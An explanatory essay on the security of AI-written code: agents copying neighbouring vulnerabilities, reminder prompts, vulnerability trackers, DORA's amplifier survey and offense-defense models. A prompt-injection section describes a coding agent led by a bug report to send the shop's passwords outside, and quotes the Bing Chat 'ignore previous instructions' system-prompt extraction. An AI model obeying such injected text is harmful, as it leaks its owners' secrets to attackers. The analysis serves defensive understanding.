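An agent may also copy a flaw from the project it is working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, using 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent has to fill in the same missing code, where the project once had a memory-safety error. The tasks differ only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contains the necessary check.

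All five agents wrote secure code less often when the neighbouring code was insecure, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91 per cent to 42 per cent. The researchers had picked places with a close parallel elsewhere in the project, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday work. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications beside unrelated ones, and the gap between secure and insecure neighbours averaged only about 8 points across three agents.

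### Asking for security, and asking for a review

Before coding assistants, students who received no instruction about security stored no passwords securely. Models may also need to be told to write secure code. Wu and colleagues gave four of their agents all 450 tasks again, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
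|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four, a one-sentence reminder added 16 to 22 points with almost no loss of function, which means that much of the poor default result does not come from a lack of knowledge. But even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were vulnerable, and the reminder hardly helped with private data.

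In the experiment with neighbouring code, Sun and colleagues found that a similar reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100 per cent when the rest of the project was secure and to 68 per cent when it was not. But telling the agents to follow the project's existing style, as many companies would want, made all five more sensitive to insecure neighbouring code. A warning not to copy bugs reduced the harm from bad examples, but in the web applications it also reduced the benefit from good ones.

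Coding agents can often find flaws in their own code when asked to look for them. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable code from three agents and asked each one whether its code contained any bugs. The agents named the exact flaw in 70 per cent of cases, though they had almost never mentioned it unprompted. Repairing every flaw they named would still leave about 30 per cent in place. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the result does not show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code, which would add work for a team that has to read every warning.

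Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve the code their participants had written with it, "based on security best practices". Copilot corrected the outdated encryption in 13 of 14 cases but added the missing check of the server's name in only 42 per cent. In the Gmail task it overlooked three missing protections. The model was an older one. As in the reminder experiment, prompting worked best for flaws with a standard, local repair.

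A second model may catch what the first one misses. The best of Wu and colleagues' six agents solved 25 per cent of the tasks securely, but 44 per cent were solved securely by at least one of the six. Choosing among their answers would reach 44 per cent only if somebody recognised the secure one every time, and people cannot be relied on to do that. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites interviews in which developers were confident that they could spot flaws in AI-written code, but their performance did not justify that confidence.

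### How much the rates exaggerate

All the high failure rates come from tasks that researchers chose because a careless answer would be insecure. Such tasks are a sensible way to compare models, but they do not measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Sandoval and colleagues cite a test of Copilot on general programming puzzles in which an analyser found certain weaknesses in about 2 per cent of answers, compared with the 40 per cent that Pearce and colleagues had found. The puzzles offer few chances to make a security mistake, so 2 per cent is probably too low for real software, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between that and 40 per cent.

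Static analysers add errors of their own. Sandoval and colleagues rejected CodeQL because it raised too many false alarms and missed too much. Mousavi and colleagues tried a specialised analyser that failed to detect the mistakes they were looking for. Veracode judged its 2025 results with its own analyser, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). If that analyser flags some harmless code no matter what the model writes, no model can improve its score on those tasks, which would help to keep the average flat. Veracode also sells products that address the problem it reports. Still, tests that use real attacks give results at least as bad, so analyser errors alone do not explain the weakness of default AI code.

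The biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues recruited no human group, and Veracode's reports give no human score. One substitute is to test whether a model repeats a mistake in the same place where a programmer made it. Mousavi and colleagues describe a study of this kind by Asare and colleagues, in which Copilot reproduced about 33 per cent of the human flaws. The study is sometimes taken to mean that Copilot is no worse than people.

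Tests built from programmers' past mistakes don't establish that a model is more careful than programmers. Suppose programmers and a model each forget a certain check one time in three, at random. Researchers collect 90 places where a programmer forgot it and have the model write the code for each. The model forgets the check in about 30 of them, so it looks three times as careful even though both forget equally often. The same selection affects Wu and colleagues' tasks, where the original developers would score zero because the researchers started from their mistakes. A fair comparison needs new programmers who work from the same descriptions as the model. The small user studies come closest to this, and their results range from clearly worse with an assistant to no different.

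### What follows for the amplification claim

If "amplifies" means more flaws of the same kinds, the user studies give it moderate support, mainly because assisted programmers produced more code. In two of the three experiments, flaw rates were similar with and without an assistant, but assisted programmers finished more. Whether this happens at work depends on whether programmers use the time they save to write more code or to check it more, which experiments with fixed tasks cannot show. The failure rates reported by Veracode and by Wu and colleagues cannot show whether AI increases flaws either, because they have no comparable rate for human-written code.

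Sun and colleagues provide more direct support for the second meaning, that an organisation's existing habits now have larger effects. They found that the same agent wrote mostly secure code in a well-kept project and often insecure code in a neglected one. People also copy from their surroundings, as the insecure Stack Overflow code in Android apps showed, and nobody has measured whether agents do so more than people.

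Another part of the claim is that AI adds few new kinds of weakness, which none of these experiments could have refuted. Nearly all of them checked the code only for known weaknesses, so code with an unfamiliar kind of flaw would have passed as secure.

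## AI-written code in real projects, and weaknesses that coding agents add

Laboratory tasks cannot show how many AI-written flaws reach users, because in real projects people edit the model's code, reviewers reject some of it, and much of the rest does nothing an attacker could abuse. Field studies examine the code that projects keep, but researchers must first work out whether a person or a model wrote it. Git records the account that made each commit (a saved change), and that account often belongs to a person even if a model wrote every line. Some tools sign their commits, for example with a line naming Claude Code as co-author, but others leave no trace.

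### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. Its name comes from "vibe coding", which means letting a model write software without reading the result closely. According to its method page, the tracker starts from a published vulnerability, finds the commit that fixed it, and uses Git's blame command, much as Li and Paxson did, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. If that earlier commit has the signature of one of 40 AI tools, a language model checks whether the commit caused it.

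By 24 March 2026 the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, including 43 of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. The March count alone is higher than the 18 cases that Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports for 2025.

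The tracker could trace a fix for only 24 per cent of the advisories, about 11,200, and the 78 cases linked to AI tools make up roughly 0.7 per cent of those. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had recently produced over 4 per cent of public commits on GitHub. The 0.7 and 4 per cent figures cover different periods, so they don't show that AI code is several times safer than human code. Flaws often survive for years before anyone fixes them, so many of those fixed in early 2026 probably date from before coding agents were common. For the same reason, the AI count will probably keep rising for years even if AI code is no worse than human code.

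The tracker also misses cases. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, has more than 300 security advisories, and Zhao says its developers rely heavily on AI. But the developers removed most of the signatures left by AI tools, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases. He estimates that the true number across open-source software is 400 to 700, five to ten times what the tracker detects, though this is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw that may not be typical. The tracker's counts also can't be used to rank the tools by safety. Claude Code appears most often partly because it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

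Git blame also has little to trace when a fix only adds missing code, as in the caption library. Zhao's example of a typical agent mistake is a feature built without authentication, so the tracker may be least reliable for the flaws that worry him most.

Most of the flaws it finds are old kinds, such as command injection and authentication bypass. In one OpenClaw case, the program kept a list of people allowed to message the agent, but accepted messages from everyone if the list was empty. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 rule of refusing access unless it is explicitly granted would have prevented this.

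### Half a million code samples

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compares over half a million samples, sorting their security flaws by the categories of a standard public list. Its AI samples come directly from models, which avoids the problem of identifying which code AI wrote. The human code was more complex and harder to maintain, while the AI code was more repetitive and had more unused parts and leftover debugging code. High-severity vulnerabilities were more common in the AI code.

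This study comes closest to the human comparison that the laboratory tests lacked, and the models did worse than people. However, the AI samples never went through a project, where a programmer or an automatic check would remove much of the unused code and debugging code, and perhaps some of the vulnerabilities. If the human samples had already been reviewed, as published code often has been, the study compared reviewed code with first drafts. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) extends the comparison to C and notes that direct security comparisons between people and AI are still narrow.

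### Pull requests and commits from coding agents

A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Most studies of agents' pull requests use a collection called AIDev, which ends on 1 August 2025. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) describes the part of AIDev that covers popular projects. That part contains 33,078 pull requests from five agents. OpenAI's Codex opened 21,779 of them, so findings about "agents" in this data are mostly about Codex as it was in mid-2025.

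Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, picked out the 675 pull requests that concerned security, about 2 per cent of the collection. The recurring weaknesses were familiar: injection, search patterns that hostile input can make extremely slow, and path traversal, the mistake in the "/safedir/../secrets" example. Santos (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used the same collection and found that maintainers merged security-related pull requests less often than others and took longer to review them, so reviewers seem to treat such changes with care. But a flaw can just as easily arrive in a pull request that adds an ordinary feature and doesn't mention security, and studies that select by topic leave those out.

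The collection also misses agents' work that people submit as their own. For this reason, *AgenTag* (2026) calls the submitting account an unreliable indicator of authorship. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a classifier that identifies which of the five agents opened a pull request. It scores 97.2 per cent on a measure that counts both misses and false matches. The paper warns that datasets of supposedly human code, including 6,618 pull requests in AIDev, may contain agents' code.

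Zhao's team hopes to recognise AI code from the code alone. *AgenTag* gives some reason for doubt, because it distinguished between agents by their descriptions of their changes, and the code itself added almost nothing. But distinguishing an agent from a person is a different task. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses that task for unsigned commits.

Counts of AI-authored commits may miss a lot of AI-written code. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes 205 projects with recorded sessions between programmers and AI. In 57 per cent of them, no commit counted as AI-authored. Some of those sessions may have produced nothing worth keeping, but that seems unlikely to explain so many projects. The paper also points out that earlier error measurements miss mistakes that someone fixed before committing the code.

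*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, provides the most favourable evidence for agents. If agents wrote unusually buggy code, people should often have to fix bugs soon after an agent's commit. For Claude Code and two other agents, human bug fixes followed only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as chance would predict. The paper attributes this to developers giving these agents a lot of bug-fixing and maintenance work. The measure also counts only fixes by people, so it misses any bugs that agents fix themselves. It also covers all bugs, not just security flaws, which can stay hidden for years.

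AI code looks worse than human code in the large sample comparison but better in the census. Neither result establishes whether AI code in real projects has more vulnerabilities per line.

### DORA's "amplifier"

The phrase "AI is an amplifier" comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research group that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from technology professionals in June and July 2025. It concludes that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. This is the second of the three meanings of amplification, in which existing habits have larger effects.

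The survey asked people how much they had relied on AI at work over the last three months, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. DORA combined the answers into a score for AI adoption and compared people whose scores differed but whose situations were otherwise similar. Those with higher scores reported better code and faster delivery. They also reported less stable releases, with more of them needing immediate repair or made only to fix problems caused by an incident.

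In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2 per cent increase in instability and slightly slower delivery. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability. DORA also checked whether AI made instability less harmful, for example because teams could repair things faster, and found no evidence that it did.

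Stability and security are separate properties of a release. An update that breaks the online shop's checkout page counts as a failure within minutes, but one with a missing length check may count as a success for years. Poor testing could cause both problems, so the result is relevant to security, but only indirectly.

The survey also cannot show that AI caused the instability. Suppose a company sets an impossible deadline, and its programmers respond by using more AI and skipping tests. AI use and failed releases would rise together, although the deadline caused both. Instability may also come first, if a team overworked by constant incidents turns to AI for help. DORA tries to account for such possibilities by diagramming what it thinks causes what and adjusting for the factors it measured, such as experience. The adjustment works only if the diagram is right and leaves out nothing important.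 DORA describes the results as "principled comparisons".

The findings also rely on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19 per cent while the developers believed they were 20 per cent more efficient. Because trust is part of the adoption score, people who think well of AI will also tend both to score higher on adoption and to rate their code more generously. The instability result is probably more trustworthy, since enthusiasts have no obvious reason to report more failures.

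The survey may also provide little evidence about agents, because 61 per cent of respondents had never let AI work on its own in the background.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to calculating financial returns and does not include a new annual survey. It repeats the amplifier finding and adds a "verification tax", the time that developers spend checking generated code. InfoQ (2026) quotes DORA's advice to treat the guide's calculations as "a high-uncertainty estimate". The guide is more useful here for its description of a developer who writes code much faster with an assistant, but whose code then piles up waiting for a manual security review.

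### Fewer flaws per line, more flaws in total

Even if AI code turns out to have fewer flaws per line, the total can still rise, because

flaws introduced = flaws per line × lines written

If flaws per line fall by 20 per cent while the amount of code written rises by 50 per cent, the total number of flaws rises by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Flaws per line would have to fall by a third to offset the extra code.

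Output may be rising by more than that. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, found that the use of AI assistants was associated with 98 per cent more merged pull requests, while organisations' overall delivery stayed flat (Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents these figures next to DORA's). If the pull requests stayed the same size, flaws per line would have to fall by about half to keep the total number of flaws from rising. But the pull requests may well have changed in size, and flaws in merged code do no harm if the code never reaches a customer.

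How many flaws reach users also depends on review. Suppose a company writes 100,000 lines of code a year with five flaws per thousand lines, and its reviewers read all of it and catch half the flaws. AI then changes the flaw density and the amount of code written as in the calculation above.

| | Lines merged | Flaws in the code | Caught in review | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
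| With AI, review grows with output | 150,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| With AI, review stays the same and everything is merged | 150,000 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| With AI, review stays the same and only reviewed code is merged | 100,000 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The model and the reviewers are equally good in all three AI cases, but the number of shipped flaws ranges from 20 per cent below the old level to 60 per cent above it, depending entirely on what the company does with code that nobody has time to read. The example is invented, but it shows how a company's habits could matter more with AI. This fits DORA's description of AI as an "amplifier", although DORA did not measure vulnerabilities.

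Reviewers appear to be short of time. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) lists two settings that GitHub introduced in 2026, one in February to control access to pull requests and one in June to limit how many an outsider can have open at once. Projects would probably not need such a limit if they could comfortably review every pull request. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The share of developers who saved at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

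In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, DORA's lead, Harvey (2026), treats code review as a bottleneck that companies must get past. That makes sense for delivery speed, but it helps security only if something else catches what the reviewers used to catch. Models can do part of that work, as Sun and colleagues' agents did when asked to check their own code. If a company runs such a check on every change, its review capacity grows with its output and could overtake it.

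### When an agent obeys what it reads

Prompt injection is the strongest counterexample to the amplification claim, but these field studies could hardly have found it. The Georgia Tech tracker starts from a commit that fixes a flaw, and prompt injection often has no such commit because the program may be working as its developers wrote it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. Suppose the online shop's coding agent is asked to fix a bug that a customer reported. The bug is real, but the report also contains a sentence asking any AI assistant to send the shop's passwords to an outside address. A programmer would be alarmed by that sentence, but the agent may follow it, since it has access to the files and the network, and nothing in its input reliably marks the sentence as a customer's words rather than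 an order from its owner. An attacker could also put the text on a web page or in the documentation of a package that the agent installs.

IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* uses a well-known early case as its real-world example. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and reveal the text at the beginning of the document above. Bing Chat disclosed the instructions Microsoft had given it. Liu typed the words himself, and the harm was slight. A coding agent is more exposed than a chatbot like this because strangers can write the text it reads and it can do much more than answer questions.

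Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which works when a program pastes a user's input directly into a database command. In both attacks, a system treats text from an outsider as an instruction.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries everywhere. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the customer's text, and sends the text separately. The database parses the command without the text, so it never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains.

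A language model has no such slot. It receives its owner's instructions and the customer's report as one sequence of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and predicts what comes next. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls these models "inherently confusable". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's David C as writing that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the report as data only, and the model may follow that label most of the time. But the label is also text, and an attacker can try to write something more persuasive.

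This is even harder for a coding agent, which is useful because it acts on what it reads. If a project's documentation gives a command for running the tests, the agent should usually run it. A strict rule never to follow instructions found in files would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing much of its work.

### New weakness or old?

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never have a cure like the one found for SQL injection. Many people see prompt injection as a version of SQL injection, and the agency objects that this leads them to expect a similar cure. The comparison is still reasonable, because the two have the same general cause and developers can learn from it not to trust outside text.

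The NCSC firmly distinguishes this weakness from SQL injection, but still compares it to another old problem, the "confused deputy". This is a program that is tricked into misusing its special permissions by someone who lacks them. An old fix is to make the program act only with the permissions of whoever made the request. That requires knowing who made each request, but an agent that has read an owner's instructions, a customer's report and a web page may not be able to tell which of them led to its next action. The Record reports that, according to the NCSC, the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

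People also lack a firm boundary between data and instructions, which is perhaps a better argument for calling the weakness old than either comparison. A clerk who pays a false invoice has obeyed text from an outsider. Companies have not eliminated this problem in decades, so they limit what each employee can do and require a second person to approve large payments. Both measures are close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, and both work for agents. If the shop's agent cannot read the password file, the sentence in the bug report cannot make it reveal the contents.

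An attacker who wants to fool an agent can often get the same model, test thousands of wordings in private, and then use the best one against everyone whose agent runs on that model. With a human clerk, the attacker gets only a few tries, and the next clerk may be more suspicious.

Prompt injection still counts as a new kind of weakness, because the fix for SQL injection does not work against it and older precautions only limit the damage. This one exception is consistent with the claim that AI adds few new kinds of weakness. Its importance depends on what people allow their agents to do, and the NCSC advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use.

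Following that advice restricts what a system can do, whereas most of the older repairs, such as a length check or a parameterised query, take almost nothing away from a program. The NCSC mentions one proposed protection against prompt injection whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency as saying that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

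## Models of when AI favours attackers or defenders

Several researchers have modelled how attackers and defenders compete, and who gains when both get faster. Their answers depend mainly on how many flaws exist, what share of them each side finds, and how quickly defenders repair them. These models go beyond the common saying that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must close them all, which the National Academies repeat as the basic imbalance of the field. Taken literally, the saying implies that AI will mostly help attackers, because it can keep searching until it finds a gap that the defenders missed.

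### One way in, but several steps

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), from an industry body, puts the saying in mathematical form as an "OR-of-ANDs". A break-in succeeds if any one path works, but a path works only if every step on it does. With *n* independent paths of *s* steps each, and a probability *p* that a step succeeds,

chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − *p*^*s*)^*n*

The saying that an attacker only has to succeed once accounts for the many paths into a system, but not for the steps that must all succeed along each path. If an attacker tries 100 paths of three steps, and each step works 10 per cent of the time, the probability of getting in is 9.5 per cent. If AI doubles the success rate of each step to 20 per cent, that probability rises to 55 per cent. If the defender then adds a fourth step to every path, such as a second proof of identity, and it also works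 for the attacker 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 15 per cent.

The steps of a real attack are rarely independent, since one stolen administrator password may get the attacker through several of them. Some attacks need only one step. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other users' private data directly from a website's server. There were few other defences because such servers have to accept connections from anyone.

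Defenders also have advantages that the saying leaves out. They can search their code before anyone else sees it and decide how to arrange their networks. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws, while an intruder risks detection by scanning it on the victim's machine or sending it elsewhere. This advantage doesn't apply to open-source software, which attackers can search on their own computers. Defenders can also prepare backups, manual controls and, in elections, paper ballots to limit the damage of a successful attack.

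### Counting costs and benefits

Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, thinks it makes no sense to ask whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace as a whole. Her paper *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) compares the two sides one operation at a time. For each side, she subtracts the operation's cost from its benefit, then compares the attacker's result with the defender's to find the balance between them.

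Her main case is Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set back the nuclear programme by less than three months. Most of the money went on intelligence, because not everything an attacker must know about running centrifuges is stored on a computer. Comparing costs alone would not show why the attack could still seem worthwhile, which is that both sides valued the nuclear programme at far more than they spent.

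Slayton attributes most of the attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to poor management among defenders. The Slammer worm and the Equifax breach fit her account, because the victims had not installed available patches. Organisations can learn to scan and update their systems, so in her view the balance depends partly on skill.

Skilled people were the largest cost for both attackers and defenders in the Stuxnet case, and AI can now do some of their work. The security researcher Mark Dowd divides an attacker's cost for an exploit into three parts: finding the flaw, turning it into a reliable exploit, and keeping that exploit working (Dowd, 2021, in *Security Technology Arms Race 2021*). AI could make all three cheaper, but faster patching would push the cost of keeping an exploit working back up.

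The figures for these costs are too poor to compare totals before and after AI. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of about a million. The more useful models therefore count flaws and time instead of money.

### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

How much a fix helps defenders depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) frame this as a question of whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a program with six noticeably safer, but in a program with 6,000 it makes no noticeable difference and wastes the money spent on it.

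If an attacker has found 10 flaws at random in a program that contains 100, each fix has a 10 per cent chance of removing one of the attacker's flaws. If the program contains 10,000, the chance is 0.1 per cent. To remove half of the attacker's flaws, defenders would have to fix about half of all the flaws, which is 50 in the first program and 5,000 in the second. The outcome therefore depends on the share of flaws that defenders find and fix.

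In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, as one would expect if the supply were practically endless. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Rescorla (2004) argued that there is no reason to expect break-ins from a flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds and keeps secret. Publishing a patch, however, exposes everyone who is slow to install it.

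His reasoning implies a break-even point. Call the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway *r*. Publication prevents harm only in those cases, so it pays if

*r* × harm from a secret attack > harm to people who patch late

The secret attack must be more than ten times as harmful as the attacks on late patchers if *r* is 10 per cent, and more than a thousand times as harmful if *r* is 0.1 per cent.

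Thor Lancelot Simon objected in the same discussion that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied this enough. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* found signs that OpenBSD was running out of old flaws, but he later added a note that the larger study with Schechter found a slower decline that began later.

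Figures from a later economic model suggest that attackers and defenders found few of the same flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that Katie Moussouris, a specialist in paying researchers for bugs, put the overlap at 9 per cent in young software and 0.8 per cent in mature products. If both sides searched at random, overlap should rise as a program runs out of flaws. One possible explanation for the fall is that both sides find the same easy flaws early on, and the remaining ones are hard enough that each expert finds different ones.

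These figures come from a time when search depended on scarce experts. A thorough AI search could raise the overlap because each side would cover more of the code, and two sides using the same AI might notice the same things. For example, two firms independently found the same critical PHP flaw in 2026, though a single case is weak evidence about the rate.

Defenders can also avoid the problem by removing a whole class of flaws at once. Aitel and Geer think AI tools may do this, which would make the density of flaws matter less. Android's move to Rust worked similarly, because the language prevented memory-safety errors that someone would otherwise have had to find.

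### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, turned the sparse-or-dense question into a formula. A program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random. Defenders miss a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all flaws, so they also miss that fraction of the attackers' flaws on average. The expected number that only the attackers know is

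*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attackers know of, on average, 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 flaws that the defenders have missed. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

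They compare it to a wall along a border. Half a wall gives little protection because the enemy can walk round it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a thinly spread army leaves gaps and a large one can hold the whole front.

The number of secret flaws attackers have peaks when defenders find half of all flaws. This holds even if defenders search twice as hard as attackers, although the peak is then half as high. If AI makes both sides' searches more productive, its effect depends on whether defenders end up finding less or more than half of the flaws.

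The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that each finds them in proportion to its effort, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns to effort would not change the basic pattern, and that defenders gain if both sides tend to find the same flaws. The third assumption is less plausible now that AI assistants write so much new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence wins decisively in the long run only if defenders find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appear.

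The formula also rests on an assumption that matters even more for AI, that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as defenders find it. But the caption library's flaw was still in the old photo kiosk long after the patch. If, before an attack, defenders close only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find, the number attackers can use becomes *A* × (*N* − *fD*)/*N*.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable by attackers if defenders close all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders close half |
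|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

When defenders fix half or less of the bugs they find, the turning point never comes, and every increase in search on both sides helps attackers. This is probably the most important qualification to the hope that AI will find all the bugs, and it applies even if AI does find them all.

### A queue that grows faster than it shrinks

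Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair as a queue in which newly found flaws wait until someone has time for them. In simplified form, *U* is the number of undiscovered flaws, *λ* is the share of them that people find each week without AI, and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds up discovery. If every finding needs repair, the number that join the queue each week is

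*a* = *k* × *λ* × *U*

The team can repair at most *μ* flaws a week. The backlog stays short if *a* is below *μ*, but grows by *a* − *μ* flaws a week if *a* is above it.

A hypothetical company has 2,000 undiscovered flaws, finds 2 per cent of them (40) a week and can repair 50. If an AI tool multiplies discovery by 2.5, to 100 flaws a week, 500 will be waiting for repair after ten weeks, and a flaw added to the end of the queue will wait ten weeks. The backlog grows if the tool speeds up discovery by a factor of more than 1.25 (50/40).

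Discovery will slow from 100 a week as the AI uses up the limited stock of undiscovered flaws. Faghani allows for this by letting *U* fall as people find flaws and rise as programmers add new ones. If this company's programmers add 40 a week, discovery slowly drops back towards 40. The backlog is then about 370 after ten weeks, peaks at about 640 after 36 weeks, and disappears after a little over two years. By then the company has about 800 undiscovered flaws, down from 2,000. But if coding assistants raised the number of new flaws above 50 a week, the backlog would never clear.

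The total number of unrepaired flaws, known and unknown, falls throughout these two years because the team repairs 50 a week and programmers add only 40. A growing backlog therefore doesn't mean the software is getting worse. However, the flaws in the queue used to be safe because nobody knew about them, and attackers with similar tools can now find them.

Faghani assumes that when a team receives more findings than it can assess, it gets worse at picking out the urgent ones, so it may deal with trivial flaws before a critical one. He also calculates how long a flaw is exposed by subtracting the time attackers need to build a working exploit from the time defenders need to repair the flaw. If the repair takes 60 days and the exploit takes 45, the flaw is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to 5 days, defenders must finish the repair within 20 days to keep the exposure from growing.

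Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems in which AI had made discovery eight times faster. He compared two remedies in a network where a few systems have very many connections. Doubling repair capacity left the measure of compromised systems at 0.66. Segmentation, which weakens connections to make it harder for an intruder to move between systems, left it at 0.83 when it cut connection strength by 60 per cent. Using both left it at 0.62. These results do not fit the abstract's claim that segmentation can do more than faster repair in such networks. All the inputs are invented, so the simulation mostly shows how the equations behave.

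### When faster patching is not enough

Faghani worries mainly about too much discovery, but *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) finds a situation in which too little discovery is the problem. The paper follows a single flaw from its creation and counts how often attackers exploit it before the patch is complete.

Their model uses these rates, which can be read as per week:

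- *γ*: new flaws appear.
- *δ*: defenders discover a given flaw. At *δ* = 0.25, this takes four weeks on average.
- *μ*: the team completes patches while it has flaws to work on. Because new flaws keep arriving, its spare capacity is *μ* − *γ*, and a discovered flaw takes 1/(*μ* − *γ*) weeks on average, including the wait.
- *λ*: each active attacker draws in another one, for example by sharing the exploit. Others arrive independently at a rate *λ*₀.
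- *θ*: the exploit rate, at which each active attacker uses the flaw and then leaves.

The number of attackers grows at the rate *κ* = *λ* − *θ*, because some arrive while others leave. The chance that the flaw is still open falls over time at a rate set by the slower of the two defensive steps, discovery and patching. The average number of exploits has a limit only if attackers multiply more slowly than that:

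*κ* < *δ* and *κ* < *μ* − *γ*

If either condition fails, the few flaws that survive unusually long attract so many attackers that the average has no upper limit, though most flaws may still attract few attacks or none.

Before AI, a flaw in the researchers' example is exploited 34 times on average. They then double the attackers' arrival rates and the defenders' discovery and patching rates. This cuts the average life of a flaw from nine weeks to less than three, but the average number of exploits becomes unlimited. No amount of patching would help, because attackers now multiply at a rate of 0.55 while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.50.

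The same formula also gives the result for other changes:

| What AI changes | Attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Patching × 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 5 |
| Attackers' arrival, discovery and patching × 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no limit |
| The same, but discovery × 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 13 |
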